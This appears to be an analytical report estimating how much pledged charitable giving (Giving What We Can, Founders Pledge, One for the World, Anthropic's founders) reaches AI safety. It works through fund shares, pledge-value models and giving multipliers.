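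The amount of the $2.15 million that reached AI work depends on the two funds' grants. The Long-Term Future Fund spent most of its money on AI risk. When it received its first payment from GWWC, it gave three examples of recent grants: $62,150 for research on debate as a way to supervise AI systems, $6,000 for a literature review on AI safety, and $27,450 for a former biosecurity executive to explore neglected areas such as digital sentience. The third would not count as AI safety on a narrow definition. The Emerging Challenges Fund divides its money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In the absence of reported figures, if we assume that the Long-Term Future Fund spent 85% on AI safety and the Emerging Challenges Fund 55%, then 70% of the Risks and Resilience Fund's money went to AI safety. That is $1.5 million since the fund started, including $0.9 million in 2025.

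The AI share could fall starting in late 2026. Donations received before October go to the two funds' final grant rounds. Giving What We Can will allocate later donations based on new evaluations, and the first covers Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It expects to hold some of the money until it finishes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. A pledger who gives to the fund in December 2026 with AI in mind may therefore support nuclear policy instead, or the money may not reach anyone for several months.

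### How much pledgers give to AI safety in a year

This evidence is indirect, but it is enough to estimate a rough range for how much pledgers give to AI safety. The calculation starts with recorded pledge donations, adds an allowance for unreported gifts, and then multiplies the total by the share that goes to catastrophic risks and by AI's part of that share. It adds the largest pledgers' donations separately because GWWC leaves them out of its totals.

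| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pledge donations per year | $33.5 million | $40 million | $43.5 million |
| Recording coefficient | 100% | 114% | 127% |
| Share to catastrophic risks | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| AI safety's part of that share | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| AI safety gifts from these pledgers | $1.7 million | $4.1 million | $11.7 million |
| AI safety gifts from the largest pledgers | $0 | $0.9 million | $5 million |
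| Total | about $1.7 million | about $5 million | about $17 million |

The low figure for recorded donations is the yearly average for 2023–2024. Giving What We Can (GWWC) reported that its measures of new pledges and pledge donations grew by 20–30% in 2025, so the middle figure is 20% above the low one and the high figure is 30% above it. The recording coefficients are GWWC's conservative and best-guess values for 2023–2024 and its earlier estimate of 127%.

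The low case takes the share going to catastrophic risks from GWWC's 2020–2022 split, and the middle case uses the same split after excluding money with no clear cause. The high case assumes that the share has roughly doubled since then as AI has become more prominent, though no donation data confirm this. AI safety's part of the share is also an assumption. The middle value matches the estimate for the Risks and Resilience Fund, and the other two allow for pledgers who divide their money more evenly between risks or concentrate it on AI.

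The four largest pledgers might together give about $10 million a year, if one gives $7 million and the others just over $1 million each. CEARCH reached a similar proportion using a different method, estimating that GWWC's ten largest pledge donors would add 22% to the value of its work on pledges. In the low case, none of the $10 million goes to AI safety. The middle case uses the same percentages as for everyone else, and in the high case half goes to AI safety.

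For the middle case, the full calculation is:

*($40 million × 1.14 + $10 million) × 0.13 × 0.70 ≈ $5.1 million*

Two of the assumptions affect the middle estimate much more than the others when each is changed alone. Raising the assumed share for catastrophic risks from 10% to 25% increases the estimate from $3.9 million to $9.7 million. Raising the assumed amount that the largest pledgers give to AI safety from nothing to $5 million increases it from $4.1 million to $9.1 million. Changing the recording coefficient, which took GWWC several surveys to estimate, moves it only between $4.5 million and $5.5 million. GWWC could therefore reduce the uncertainty most by reporting AI safety as a separate cause and stating how much its largest pledgers give to it.

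The survey offers a rough check. In 2023, about 2,840 pledgers recorded a gift, not counting the four largest donors. If each had given the $762 that the survey's pledgers gave to AI and the long-term future in 2019, the total would be $2.2 million. That is near the low estimate, but it leaves out unrecorded gifts and any growth in support for AI safety since 2019.

The low estimate may be too low, judging by the Risks and Resilience Fund. If the fund passed on $0.9 million to AI safety in 2025 and all of it came from pledgers, the fund alone would account for more than half of the $1.7 million, leaving little for direct gifts to AI safety charities, researchers and the two specialist funds. The low estimate is more plausible if much of the fund's money came from people who hadn't pledged, especially in the unusually large round of July 2025.

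All three totals include money that pledgers would have given without GWWC. Even the highest is small beside the budget of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), long the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Ben Todd estimated, in a figure cited by Rethink Priorities, that effective altruist giving to all causes was about $420 million a year around the time of the 2020 survey, and that Open Philanthropy already provided about 60% of it.

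## Annual reports of other pledge organisations

In 2025, members of Founders Pledge granted almost $298 million to charities, about nine times what GWWC recorded from its pledgers in an average year. Founders Pledge is a charity for technology entrepreneurs and investors, who promise to donate a share of what they make from selling their companies. Its programme on global catastrophic risks, which covers AI, took in $10.8 million.

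### A promise that depends on a sale

According to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, members who pledge future earnings must commit at least 5% of what they personally receive when they cash out their shares, usually because the company is sold or goes public. The average pledge is above 10%. People who are already rich can pledge a fixed sum instead, and investors can pledge part of their share of a fund's profits. Members can also set a rate that rises with their proceeds. For example, a founder who pledges 15% of the first $50 million and 80% of anything above it owes $31.5 million on proceeds of $80 million. If the company fails, the pledge is void.

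Hoble explains in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that many members sign when their company is raising its first outside money. Signing takes two minutes, and members need not give anything until they are ready. They can also choose the recipient later. Altman (2016) presented this as an advantage in *YC and Founders Pledge*, which recommended the scheme to start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator.

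Signing before a sale also gives founders a chance to plan their donations while giving costs them least. Founders Pledge's guide to planning donations, written around 2020, describes Jessica, a hypothetical Californian who expects $50 million from selling her company. Giving $5 million in cash after the sale would cost her about $2.5 million after tax relief. Giving $5 million in shares before the sale would cost her about $600,000, because she would also avoid capital gains tax on them. For a net cost of $5 million, she could give away $16 million.

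Founders Pledge members can fulfil their pledge by giving to any nonprofit in the world, including a university, an opera house or their own foundation. Some gifts to advocacy groups count, but donations to political parties and candidates do not. GWWC's pledgers, by contrast, must believe that their recipients are among the most effective.

It is unclear whether the pledge is still legally binding. A recruiting profile of Founders Pledge and its donation page at EA Funds, both from 2024 or earlier, call it a "legally binding pledge". The FAQ doesn't use that phrase, but calls the pledge "a personal commitment" and offers members an "accountability partner". Even a binding pledge would give an AI safety charity little security, because members choose recipients later and no particular charity has a claim on the money. Founders Pledge would presumably have to enforce the pledge itself, against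 people whose goodwill it needs.

### Pledged, owed and paid

The recruiting profile gives a total of more than $3 billion pledged since 2015, by apparently more than 1,500 members in 30 countries. Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary*, which uses data from March 2026, reports that members have moved over $1.7 billion to charities. That is about 57% of the older pledge total, but the gap does not mean that members have broken their pledges.

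Suppose four founders each own shares worth $20 million and pledge 10% of the proceeds:

| Founder | Pledged at signing | What happens | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | The company fails | $0 | $0 |
| B | $2 million | She still holds her shares | $0 so far | $0 |
| C | $2 million | He sells for twice the expected price | $4 million | $4 million |
| D | $2 million | She sells at the expected price | $2 million | $0.5 million |
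| Total | $8 million | | $6 million | $4.5 million |

The group has paid 56% of what it pledged and 75% of what it owes, and only D has broken her pledge. The second percentage can't be calculated for real members unless Founders Pledge publishes what those members received from sales. Its $1.7 billion total may also include gifts that members made outside their pledges, so it could overstate fulfilment as well as understate it.

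Under the FAQ, some investments made inside a donor-advised fund or private foundation can also count from the day the member puts the money in, which can be well before any charity receives it.

### What members gave in 2025

Founders Pledge reports that $196 million went to its high-impact recommendations in 2025. This was about 40% of the $493 million that members and the public have ever given to them. The largest grant so far, $23 million, went to DEPLOY/US, a climate policy nonprofit.

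The $196 million given to recommended charities equals about two thirds of the $298 million that members donated, but the share of members' money that followed the researchers' advice is probably lower, because non-members also give to those charities. Founders Pledge calculates that for every dollar donated to it, it moved $31.10 to charities, of which $16.90, or 54%, went to its recommendations. The two sets of figures would be consistent if non-members had given about $63 million in addition to the members' $298 million.

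The $31.10 return is impressive, but it measures money moved, with no visible deduction for gifts that members would have made anyway. GWWC estimates that it caused 32.7% of its pledgers' donations. If the same were true of Founders Pledge, each dollar would have caused about $10 of giving, though the real figure could be higher or lower. Henry Stanley, a member quoted in the report, says that being among people who pledge a large part of a sale changed his sense of what was normal. Such a change could lead to donations that would not otherwise have happened. But Founders Pledge chose the quotation, and a founder who already runs a family foundation might have given just as much without signing.

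The $10.8 million for catastrophic risks is 3.6% of what Founders Pledge members gave. GWWC's pledgers probably give about $7 million a year to the same risks, out of a far smaller total. *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that giving to the Founders Pledge programme rose 277% in 2025, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024.

The report has no separate total for AI. It names ten grants, and four of them explicitly concern AI:

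- an unofficial dialogue on AI governance in Northeast Asia, run by the Center for a New American Security
- AI journalism, through the Tarbell Center
- work on AI and biosecurity at the Institute for Progress
- teaching about AI at the Arms Control Negotiation Academy

The report gives amounts for only two of the ten grants it names, $400,000 and $250,000, and both are mainly about nuclear weapons. If the AI grants were of similar size, they came to about $1.3 million. If AI received the same share of the money as of the named grants, it received about $4.3 million. Both guesses are below the roughly $5 million that GWWC's pledgers may give to AI safety in a year, although Founders Pledge members may also fund AI groups that its researchers don't recommend.

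Some of the $10.8 million may not have reached anyone yet. The programme had 15 grantees in 2025, and if each received the average of the two known grants, the total would be about $4.9 million. The $10.8 million also includes members' direct gifts to recommended charities and contributions to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to give more in the distant future.

### Choosing grants to calm great-power rivalry

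In 2025, researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which GWWC also lists on its platform, concentrated on competition between the United States, China and Russia, which they saw as a source of danger. They wanted to strengthen diplomatic channels, pay for research, and train or place people who could respond to a crisis. Within those areas, they looked for people with a record of completing policy projects and for subjects neglected in talks between governments. Where they found no suitable project, they helped start one.

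Pacific Forum, for example, received $250,000 for a new three-way dialogue on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. In such meetings, known as Track II diplomacy, experts and former officials can discuss things that serving diplomats cannot. Another $400,000 went to two research groups studying how to end a nuclear war after it has begun, a question that has received much less money than prevention.

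A donor worried about AI might support this approach because rivalry gives governments a reason to deploy powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Better communication could slow that race, and would also help against nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But a company could lose control of an AI system even without any rivalry, and none of the four AI grants funds technical research to prevent that. Donors should therefore value the fund more if they think the main problem is states rushing to compete than if they think it is that nobody knows how to make the systems safe.

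The results of Founders Pledge's risk programme are hard to judge from an annual report because nobody can count wars that didn't happen. The organisation projects that its 2025 grants will protect 29.8 million children from parasitic worms and enrol 736,000 infants in vaccination programmes, but for the risk programme it lists activities, such as restarting conversations and building professional networks.

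### Smaller promises

One for the World asks mostly students and young professionals to give 1% of their income, and directs them to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. Almost none of this money is likely to reach AI safety, though pledgers may technically choose any registered US charity. The group is useful here because its lapsed pledges are on record. *One For the World (OftW)*, a set of undated notes by researchers planning experiments with the group, gives approximate numbers:

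| Status | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Giving now | 700 | 16% |
| Pledged but not yet giving | 1,650 | 38% |
| Lapsed | 2,000 | 46% |

Many of the 1,650 had not broken a promise, because people often sign at university and choose a later date to start donating. At about 750 recruits a year, 1,650 people is roughly two years' worth. The lapsed donors are more informative. Only about 26% of the 2,700 people who had ever started were still giving. That is close to GWWC's finding that some 30% of pledgers record a gift after five years, but the 26% mixes people who joined at different times. Some donors may also have lapsed only because their bank cards expired, since the notes list failed payments as a separate problem to investigate.

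One for the World can see these lapses because its donors typically give monthly through its own system. Founders Pledge may go years without any payment from a member who is keeping the pledge. It would still know which members had sold their companies, at least when the sale made the news, and could publish how many of them had paid.

Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation, offers a fund for future risks, including those from AI. It is mainly a donation platform, so the money it moves is a poor measure of what pledgers give. Raising for Effective Giving has a closer historical connection to AI safety, as its supporters helped to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Professional poker players founded it in 2014 and asked other players to give at least 2% of their winnings. Poker winnings are about as uneven as start-up proceeds, so a few good tournaments could decide how much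 such a group gave in a year.

### The Anthropic founders' 80%

The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made a much larger promise. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in a January 2026 essay that they would give away 80% of their wealth. The company repeated the promise in its October filing for a stock market listing, this time as 80% of each founder's personal equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) lists the founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

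Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the listing price of $83 in November, 80% of that was worth $112 billion:

*1.69 billion × $83 × 0.80 ≈ $112 billion*

The sum changes with the share price. Fortune (2026) put Clark's wealth at $3.7 billion in January. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) put it at $23.3 billion by the end of the first day of trading.

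*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and leaves the amounts, timing and recipients open. The pledges are therefore about as strong in law as GWWC's 10% Pledge, and weaker than Founders Pledge's was, if that pledge was legally binding.

Canelakes treats the founders' promise as the least certain of three sources of charitable money from Anthropic. The table shows all three valued at $83 a share.

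| Source | Value at $83 a share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has contributed 5% of its shares; no timetable for payments |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | The company adds up to three shares for each one pledged; most staff must wait until spring 2027 to give |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Revocable; some shares may be free after about 180 days, the rest after up to a year |

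The founders can give away shares without losing control of the company. Through a special share, they will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each keeps a say in how to use it by retaining just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. In *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, Dina (2026) found in the filing that Amodei can also vote shares he has sent to two charity funds. These terms remove one common reason for a founder to delay giving.

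The founders have not promised any of the money to AI safety. Amodei's essay justified the pledge mainly by the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". One early gift may have nothing to do with AI. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the US Treasury Secretary announced that at least one co-founder would donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Anthropic also plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The founders may therefore think their donations are more useful elsewhere.

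There is still reason to expect some support for AI safety, because several founders have close ties to effective altruism, which has long treated AI risk as a priority. Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei first bonded as doctoral students over which charitable causes would do the most good. Even one per cent of $112 billion would be $1.1 billion, more than GWWC's pledgers would give to AI safety in 200 years at their estimated current rate.

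Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few earlier technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects these donors to act with more urgency because of AI's dangers and promise.

Outsiders may find it hard to check whether the founders pay. The founders may give through private foundations, which in the United States must distribute a minimum amount each year and file public tax returns, or through donor-advised funds, which have no yearly minimum. The Public Benefit Fund is a company, so it will disclose only what it chooses to, as a Cornell researcher points out in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has said the fund will report on its activities, but that commitment doesn't cover the founders' personal gifts.

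Some Anthropic donors may also be GWWC pledgers. With the most generous match, an employee who has taken the 10% Pledge and gives $10,000 in shares could send $40,000 to an AI safety charity, but only the $10,000 would count towards the pledge. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, appears to have been an early GWWC member, and he wrote about his donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010. An average founder's share of the 80% promise is about $16 billion. If a founder gave 1% of that to AI safety in a single year, the $160 million would be nearly five times the average annual total GWWC recorded from its pledgers in 2023–2024, and GWWC's rule at the time would have excluded the founder as too large a donor.

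## Models: what a new pledge is worth, and what that implies for AI safety

GWWC estimates that the average new 10% Pledge causes about $15,000 in donations to highly effective charities. It starts with the roughly $100,000 that an average pledger gives between signing and retiring, then subtracts what they would have given anyway and what goes to other recipients. AI safety gets a fraction of that $15,000.

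### From $100,000 to $15,000

Whitfield's model for 2023–2024 first projects what a new pledger will record over a career:

*Ω = Σ D × P(t) × (1 − d)^t, for t = 0 to 34*

*D* is $8,491, the average yearly gift among pledgers who record a gift. *P(t)* is the share of pledgers who record a gift in year *t*, which falls from 59% and levels off at about 28%. *d* is a yearly discount rate. The sum covers 35 years because the average pledger signs at about 30 and the model assumes retirement at 65.

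With no discount, the sum is $88,199, and unrecorded gifts bring it to about $100,600. Much of that money arrives decades later, however, and a charity that gets money early can use it at once or invest it. Whitfield therefore applies a discount of 3.5% a year, taken from British government guidance, so that a dollar given in 20 years counts as 49 cents. This reduces recorded lifetime giving to $53,445. The value of a pledge, *V*, is then

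*V = Ω × recording × effectiveness × counterfactual*

*$53,445 × 1.14 × 0.774 × 0.327 ≈ $15,400*

Adding unrecorded gifts gives about $61,000, of which $47,200 goes to highly effective charities, and GWWC caused about a third of that.

The table changes one input at a time. The rows on retention and growing gifts use GWWC's formula with different assumptions, while the other rows use GWWC's own conservative values.

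| Change | Value of a pledge |
|---|---|
| None | $15,400 |
| Only charities that GWWC recommends count as effective (50%) | $10,000 |
| The share recording a gift falls by 4% a year after year 5 | $12,000 |
| GWWC caused 26% of donations | $12,300 |
| Discount rate of 5% | $12,900 |
| No net unrecorded giving | $13,500 |
| Gifts from those who keep recording grow by 2% a year | $20,100 |
| Nobody stops recording after the first year | $29,700 |

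The estimated value of a new pledge depends most on retention, ranging from $12,000 if pledgers keep dropping out to almost $30,000 if GWWC could keep everyone who records a gift in the first year. About half of the discounted total comes from gifts made more than ten years after signing, for which GWWC has little data. GWWC plans to improve how it welcomes new pledgers and to contact those who record no gifts, according to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026).

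Giving What We Can's 2025 evaluation found faster attrition and growing gifts, yet its estimate of a new pledge's value stayed at $15,000. This is plausible, because combining the 4% yearly decline with 2% growth in gifts gives about $14,600, close to the original. The two evaluations' agreement is therefore weak evidence that either has the trends right.

The discount rate matters more to people who expect advanced AI soon. A commenter on another model of GWWC's value suggested that people very worried about AI might care only about money that arrives in the next one to five years. About $4,700 of the $15,400 comes from a pledger's first five years. A 10% discount rate, which still gives some weight to later gifts, lowers the value of a pledge to about $8,100.

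### Counting a gift when someone promises it or when they make it

GWWC has two ways to estimate what its pledges achieved in a given period. The Lifetime Giving Method multiplies the number of new pledges by the value of each. For 2023–2024, a net gain of 1,347 10% Pledges at $15,446 each comes to $20.8 million, and new Trial Pledges add $0.8 million. The Realised Giving Method counts only the donations that pledgers made in those two years. Applying the three coefficients to $66.7 million in recorded gifts gives $19.3 million.

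Suppose Ruth signs the pledge at 30 and gives $8,000 a year until she is 65. The first method counts all 35 gifts in the year she signs, and the second counts each gift when she makes it. Over a long enough period, both would count every gift once, so Whitfield expects their results to converge. Adding the two results would count her gifts twice, so GWWC averages the results instead.

The yearly totals can differ even in the long run, because only the lifetime method discounts later gifts. If recruitment and giving stayed constant for decades, the realised total would be about 65% higher than the lifetime total. The methods agree exactly only if GWWC discounts all gifts to the same date.

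The two estimates were far apart for 2020–2022, when many people were signing pledges, at $29.8 million a year by lifetime giving and $9.3 million by realised giving, in 2024 dollars. In its evaluation of those years, GWWC gave realised giving two thirds of the weight because it depends less on forecasts. In the next evaluation it weighted the methods equally, partly to reward its own staff for winning new pledges. This change leaves some giving uncounted. If Ruth had signed in 2021, the first evaluation would have counted a third of her expected 2023 gift in advance and the second would have counted half of it when she gave, so a sixth of the gift would never be counted.

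### Why the giving multiplier fell from 30 to 6

Giving What We Can (GWWC) calculates its giving multiplier by dividing the donations it caused by the amount it spent. *Our impact* explains that a multiplier below 1 would mean GWWC's funders could do more good by giving directly to the charities. The table uses GWWC's calculations for 2020–2022, in 2022 dollars, and those from its two later evaluations.

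| | 2020–2022 (three years) | 2023–2024 (two years) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused through pledges | $44.6 million | $20.4 million | – |
| Caused among other donors | $19.4 million | $7.0 million | – |
| What staff could have given if they worked elsewhere | −$2.1 million | −$3.9 million | – |
| Net value | $61.9 million | $23.5 million | $16 million |
| Spending | $2.1 million | $3.9 million | $2.3 million |
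| Giving multiplier | 30 | 6 | 7 |

Higher spending is the largest reason the multiplier fell. Whitfield calculates that the multiplier for 2023–2024 would have been about 17 if yearly costs had stayed at their 2020–2022 level. GWWC also gained about 700 new 10% Pledges a year, roughly 40% fewer than the 1,200 a year in 2020–2022. The rest of the decline comes mostly from changes in method. The newer model assumes that average giving per pledger falls over time. It also leaves out people without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more in a year, because surveys found almost no sign that GWWC had increased their giving. The old multiplier of 30 would be somewhat lower under the newer assumptions, although the new equal weighting of the two methods would by itself have raised it to 34.

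For its conservative estimate, GWWC chose the value a sceptic might choose for every input and got a multiplier of 0.9. That result depends heavily on one guess about staff. The main estimate assumes that GWWC's employees could earn twice as much elsewhere and would give half of it away, which takes 1 off the multiplier. The conservative estimate assumes they could earn four times as much, which takes off 2, and without that deduction it would be 2.9. Outside reviewers told GWWC that even the main estimate was too optimistic about what its staff could earn. The 0.9 also requires every pessimistic assumption to be right at once, so it is better read as a lower bound than as a realistic alternative.

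### Why a Trial Pledge went from $2,000 to $5,000

The value of a Trial Pledge has two parts. The average completed trial has $2,205 in recorded gifts, and the three coefficients reduce this to $637. GWWC then adds the chance that the person later takes the 10% Pledge:

*$637 + 10.0% × $15,446 ≈ $2,200*

In 2025, Giving What We Can raised the total to $5,000. It attributed the rise to better retention among people who take the 10% Pledge after a trial.

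If that explanation were right and the other inputs stayed the same, a pledge that follows a trial would have to be worth about $43,600. The earlier model produces that value only if 87% of these people record a gift every year until retirement, which would be a remarkably high rate. More likely, GWWC also raised its estimate of how many trial pledgers convert or how much they give.

The $5,000 also includes the whole value of the later pledge, though some people would have signed it without a trial. Whitfield guessed that trials accounted for 5–20% of the 10% Pledge's impact for recent groups of pledgers. GWWC leaves the value of conversions out of its giving multiplier because it already counts the later pledge there.

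GWWC advises the organisations that recruit for it to claim only part of these amounts: $10,000 for a new 10% Pledge and $2,000 for a new Trial Pledge. It reserves the rest for the work of keeping pledgers giving.

### CEARCH's model

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) built its own model to estimate what extra funding for GWWC would achieve in 2025. Its *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness* spreadsheet values a pledge at about $8,700, a little over half of GWWC's figure.

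| Input | GWWC, 2023–2024 | CEARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded lifetime giving, discounted | $53,400 | $32,300 ($3,851 a year for 8.4 discounted years) |
| Adjustment for inaccurate and missing records | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Effectiveness | 77% | 56% |
| Share caused by GWWC | 33% | 45% |
| Value of a pledge | $15,400 | $8,700 |

The models differ most in how long they expect people to give. CEARCH combined GWWC's data with outside evidence to estimate how long pledgers would continue, then discounted for inflation, uncertainty, the risk of a global catastrophe and a decline in the cost-effectiveness of top charities. It objected to the British government's 3.5% discount rate because part of that rate counts benefits for less merely because they come later.

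The 1.05 factor combines two corrections that nearly cancel. CEARCH assumes that pledgers who report gifts give 78% of what they report, then adds 34% for pledgers who give without reporting. It also found that earlier signers give more than later ones. Within each group, giving rose by about $35 a year, which could easily be chance.

CEARCH published a marginal giving multiplier (the return on additional funding) of 13 and later revised it to 10. It assumed that GWWC would raise 70% of its budget anyway, so a new donor would fund the last 30%. It also assumed steadily diminishing returns, with the first tenth of the budget buying ten units of benefit, the next tenth nine, and so on down to one. The last three tenths buy 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the 55 units, or 11% of the benefit for 30% of the money.

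CEARCH forecast 1,095 new pledges in 2025, and about 1,100 people signed. But it underestimated costs, because it used GWWC's yearly spending from 2020 to 2022, about $0.7 million, and GWWC spent $2.3 million. With the actual spending and everything else unchanged, CEARCH's marginal multiplier would be about 3.

### What the next dollar does

Vasco Grilo has argued for years that GWWC should report its marginal multiplier instead of its average. An average of 7 can include a first dollar that moved $30 and a last dollar that moved nothing, and a donor today funds the last dollar. In a comment under Whitfield's summary of the 2023–2024 evaluation, Grilo used CEARCH's figures to estimate the marginal multiplier at 17.6% of the average, or about 1.06. Grilo considered this a good result, arguing that GWWC should keep expanding until another dollar spent moves only one dollar.

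The 17.6% seems to be a mistake. Grilo divided CEARCH's estimate of the benefit from the last 30% of the budget by its estimate of the benefit from all pledge work, without adjusting for the lower cost of that 30%. CEARCH assumed that the last 30% of the money produces 11% of the benefit, which implies that the marginal multiplier is about 36% of the average. That would be 2.2 for 2023–2024, enough to justify some more spending by Grilo's rule.

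Whitfield expected the marginal multiplier to be closer to the average than CEARCH's method implies. GWWC's fixed costs, such as running the donation platform, lower the average, while most extra money goes to finding ways to recruit pledgers on a large scale. GWWC approves new recruitment work only if it expects a multiplier above 5. Whitfield did not plan to estimate the marginal multiplier, since it would soon change as funding grew. Grilo replied that a yearly estimate would still show whether GWWC had spent too little.

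GWWC's yearly totals can't reliably show the return on extra spending. Between the first two evaluations, spending rose and the value GWWC produced fell, which would make that return negative. Between 2023–2024 and 2025, each extra dollar came with around $13 of extra value. Both comparisons mix the effect of spending with changes in the wider movement. Another commenter pointed out in 2026 that results can also take more than a year to appear.

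Grilo and another commenter then asked why GWWC wanted a multiplier of 5 if anything above 1 is worth doing. Whitfield answered that the figure is partly a safety margin, because the multiplier is calculated as if all effective charities were equal, so it is lower for anyone who favours one cause. Grilo objected to Whitfield calling this neutral between causes, because a donor can choose between causes impartially and still conclude that one does far more good per dollar. GWWC in effect treats the best cause as unknown.

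Grilo has also tried to improve the model itself. In June 2025, Grilo suspected that GWWC was overvaluing new pledges by ignoring differences between people who signed in different years. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* (Grilo, 2025) fitted a separate trend to each start year and found that a pledge was worth between $21,400 and $24,000, for a multiplier of 8 or 9. This was more favourable to GWWC than Grilo had expected. But the method gives more weight to groups with more recorded money and more years of data. This favours early groups, some of which GWWC excludes as unrepresentative, over the 2020 and 2021 groups, whose average giving fell by 18% and 29% a year.

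### What a donor who cares only about AI safety should count

A donor who counts only donations to AI safety has to multiply GWWC's results by the share of donations that goes there. Grilo made a similar adjustment for the effects of farming on soil animals. Only global health donations seemed to matter for these effects, and GWWC had classified 45% of pledge donations in 2023–2024 as global health, 94% of them effective. Multiplying by both shares reduced a multiplier of 8.4 to 3.6.

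The 45% also helps in estimating AI safety's share. It was 65% in 2020–2022, so pledgers seem to have moved towards other causes, though GWWC also changed its categories and AI may not have gained most from the shift. Pledgers' recipient lists suggest that AI safety gets about 9% of their donations, with a reasonable range of 5% to 21%. At that share, GWWC's multiplier of 7 for 2025 becomes 0.6 for this donor, with a range of 0.35 to 1.5. The donor would do better by giving directly to an AI safety group unless at least a seventh of the donations GWWC causes go to AI safety.

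This conclusion depends on assigning no value to other causes. If a dollar for malaria or animal welfare is worth a tenth as much as a dollar for AI safety, the multiplier at the 9% share is about 1.3, and funding GWWC is again slightly better than giving directly to AI safety.

The same adjustment applies to recruitment. GWWC advises valuing a new pledge at $10,000 and requires a multiplier of 5, which implies that it can spend up to $2,000 to win one. For a donor who cares only about AI safety, the same pledge is worth about $900, or $2,100 at the highest share.

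### AI safety money from 1,500 new pledges

GWWC hoped for about 1,500 new 10% Pledges in 2026. The table shows estimates of what a group of that size would give to AI safety until retirement, and how much of that giving GWWC would have caused. "Falling" means the share of pledgers recording a gift declines by 4% a year after year 5, and "stable" means it stays at GWWC's plateau of 28%.

| Share to AI safety | All gifts, falling | All gifts, stable | Caused by GWWC, falling | Caused by GWWC, stable |
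|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.2 million | $7.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 9% | $9.3 million | $13.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.1 million |
| 21% | $21.8 million | $31.7 million | $3.8 million | $4.9 million |

The first two dollar columns are undiscounted totals. The last two apply GWWC's 3.5% discount and count only gifts to effective charities, assuming AI safety receives the same share of those gifts as of all gifts. If only 1,000 people sign, every figure falls by a third.

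AI safety's share of donations matters more here than retention. Going from the low share to the high one quadruples the money for AI safety, whereas the better retention raises total gifts by less than half and the gifts GWWC caused by about 30%.

At 9% and with stable retention, these pledgers would give AI safety about $0.8 million in their first year and $0.36 million a year once the number recording gifts had levelled off. They would give about $2.6 million in the first five years, of which GWWC would have caused $0.7 million.

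GWWC may have less influence on AI safety donors than on others. If it caused only 13.7% of their giving, the same share as for its major donors, the $2.1 million in the table would fall to $0.9 million.

### If a few pledgers become very rich

The average gift in GWWC's model comes from data that exclude anyone who gives more than $1 million a year on average. This average is a reasonable guide to most pledgers, but it leaves out the small chance that a new pledger makes a fortune. By GWWC's count, the ten largest pledge donors gave 27% of all recorded pledge donations in 2020–2022. Whitfield reports that the largest totals over a whole pledge reach about $30 million.

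Suppose one of the 1,500 new pledgers works at an AI company, sells shares for $100 million and gives a tenth of that to AI safety. That $10 million is almost three quarters of what the group would otherwise give to AI safety over 35 years at the 9% share, and it arrives all at once. If the pledge caused a tenth of the gift, GWWC would have added $1 million, about half as much as it adds through everyone else. If the donor would have given the money anyway, AI safety still gets $10 million, but GWWC added none of it by recruiting the pledger.

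The odds of this depend on who signs. If one pledger in 15,000 makes such a gift, a group of 1,500 can expect to give an extra $1 million to AI safety. If one in 150 does, the expected amount is $100 million, and the table above is almost irrelevant. Nobody knows the rate, or whether people who pledged on an ordinary salary still give a tenth when that means giving away millions. Past pledgers are a poor guide to the rate now that some AI company employees have become rich from their shares.

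Under GWWC's exclusion rule, a major donor who gives more can lower GWWC's measured impact. If the donor gave an average of $900,000 a year, GWWC would credit itself with about 14% of that, or roughly $123,000 a year. If the donor's average passed $1 million, the 2023–2024 method would reduce that credit to zero.

CEARCH concluded that GWWC should pay more attention to wealthy donors, with dedicated staff and events, and try to reach founders at places such as Y Combinator before they make their money. For 2026, GWWC has instead chosen to offer people with large fortunes a call or two and then refer them to other organisations.

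## Evaluation reports: how the recommended AI risk funds are chosen

Giving What We Can's researchers assess evaluators, the organisations that research charities or make grants for donors, instead of assessing AI safety charities themselves. They then recommend what the evaluators they trust have chosen. On this basis, in 2023 they recommended two outside funds to people worried about AI and other catastrophic risks. Both funds announced in 2026 that they were closing, and by early December Giving What We Can had not approved a replacement.

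### How GWWC judges an evaluator

Giving What We Can (GWWC) relies on specialists because the United States alone has more than a million charities. It counted over a dozen impact-focused evaluators, some of which recommend different charities in the same cause. Until 2023, GWWC chose between evaluators mainly by their reputation and by whether their stated approach suited its donors.

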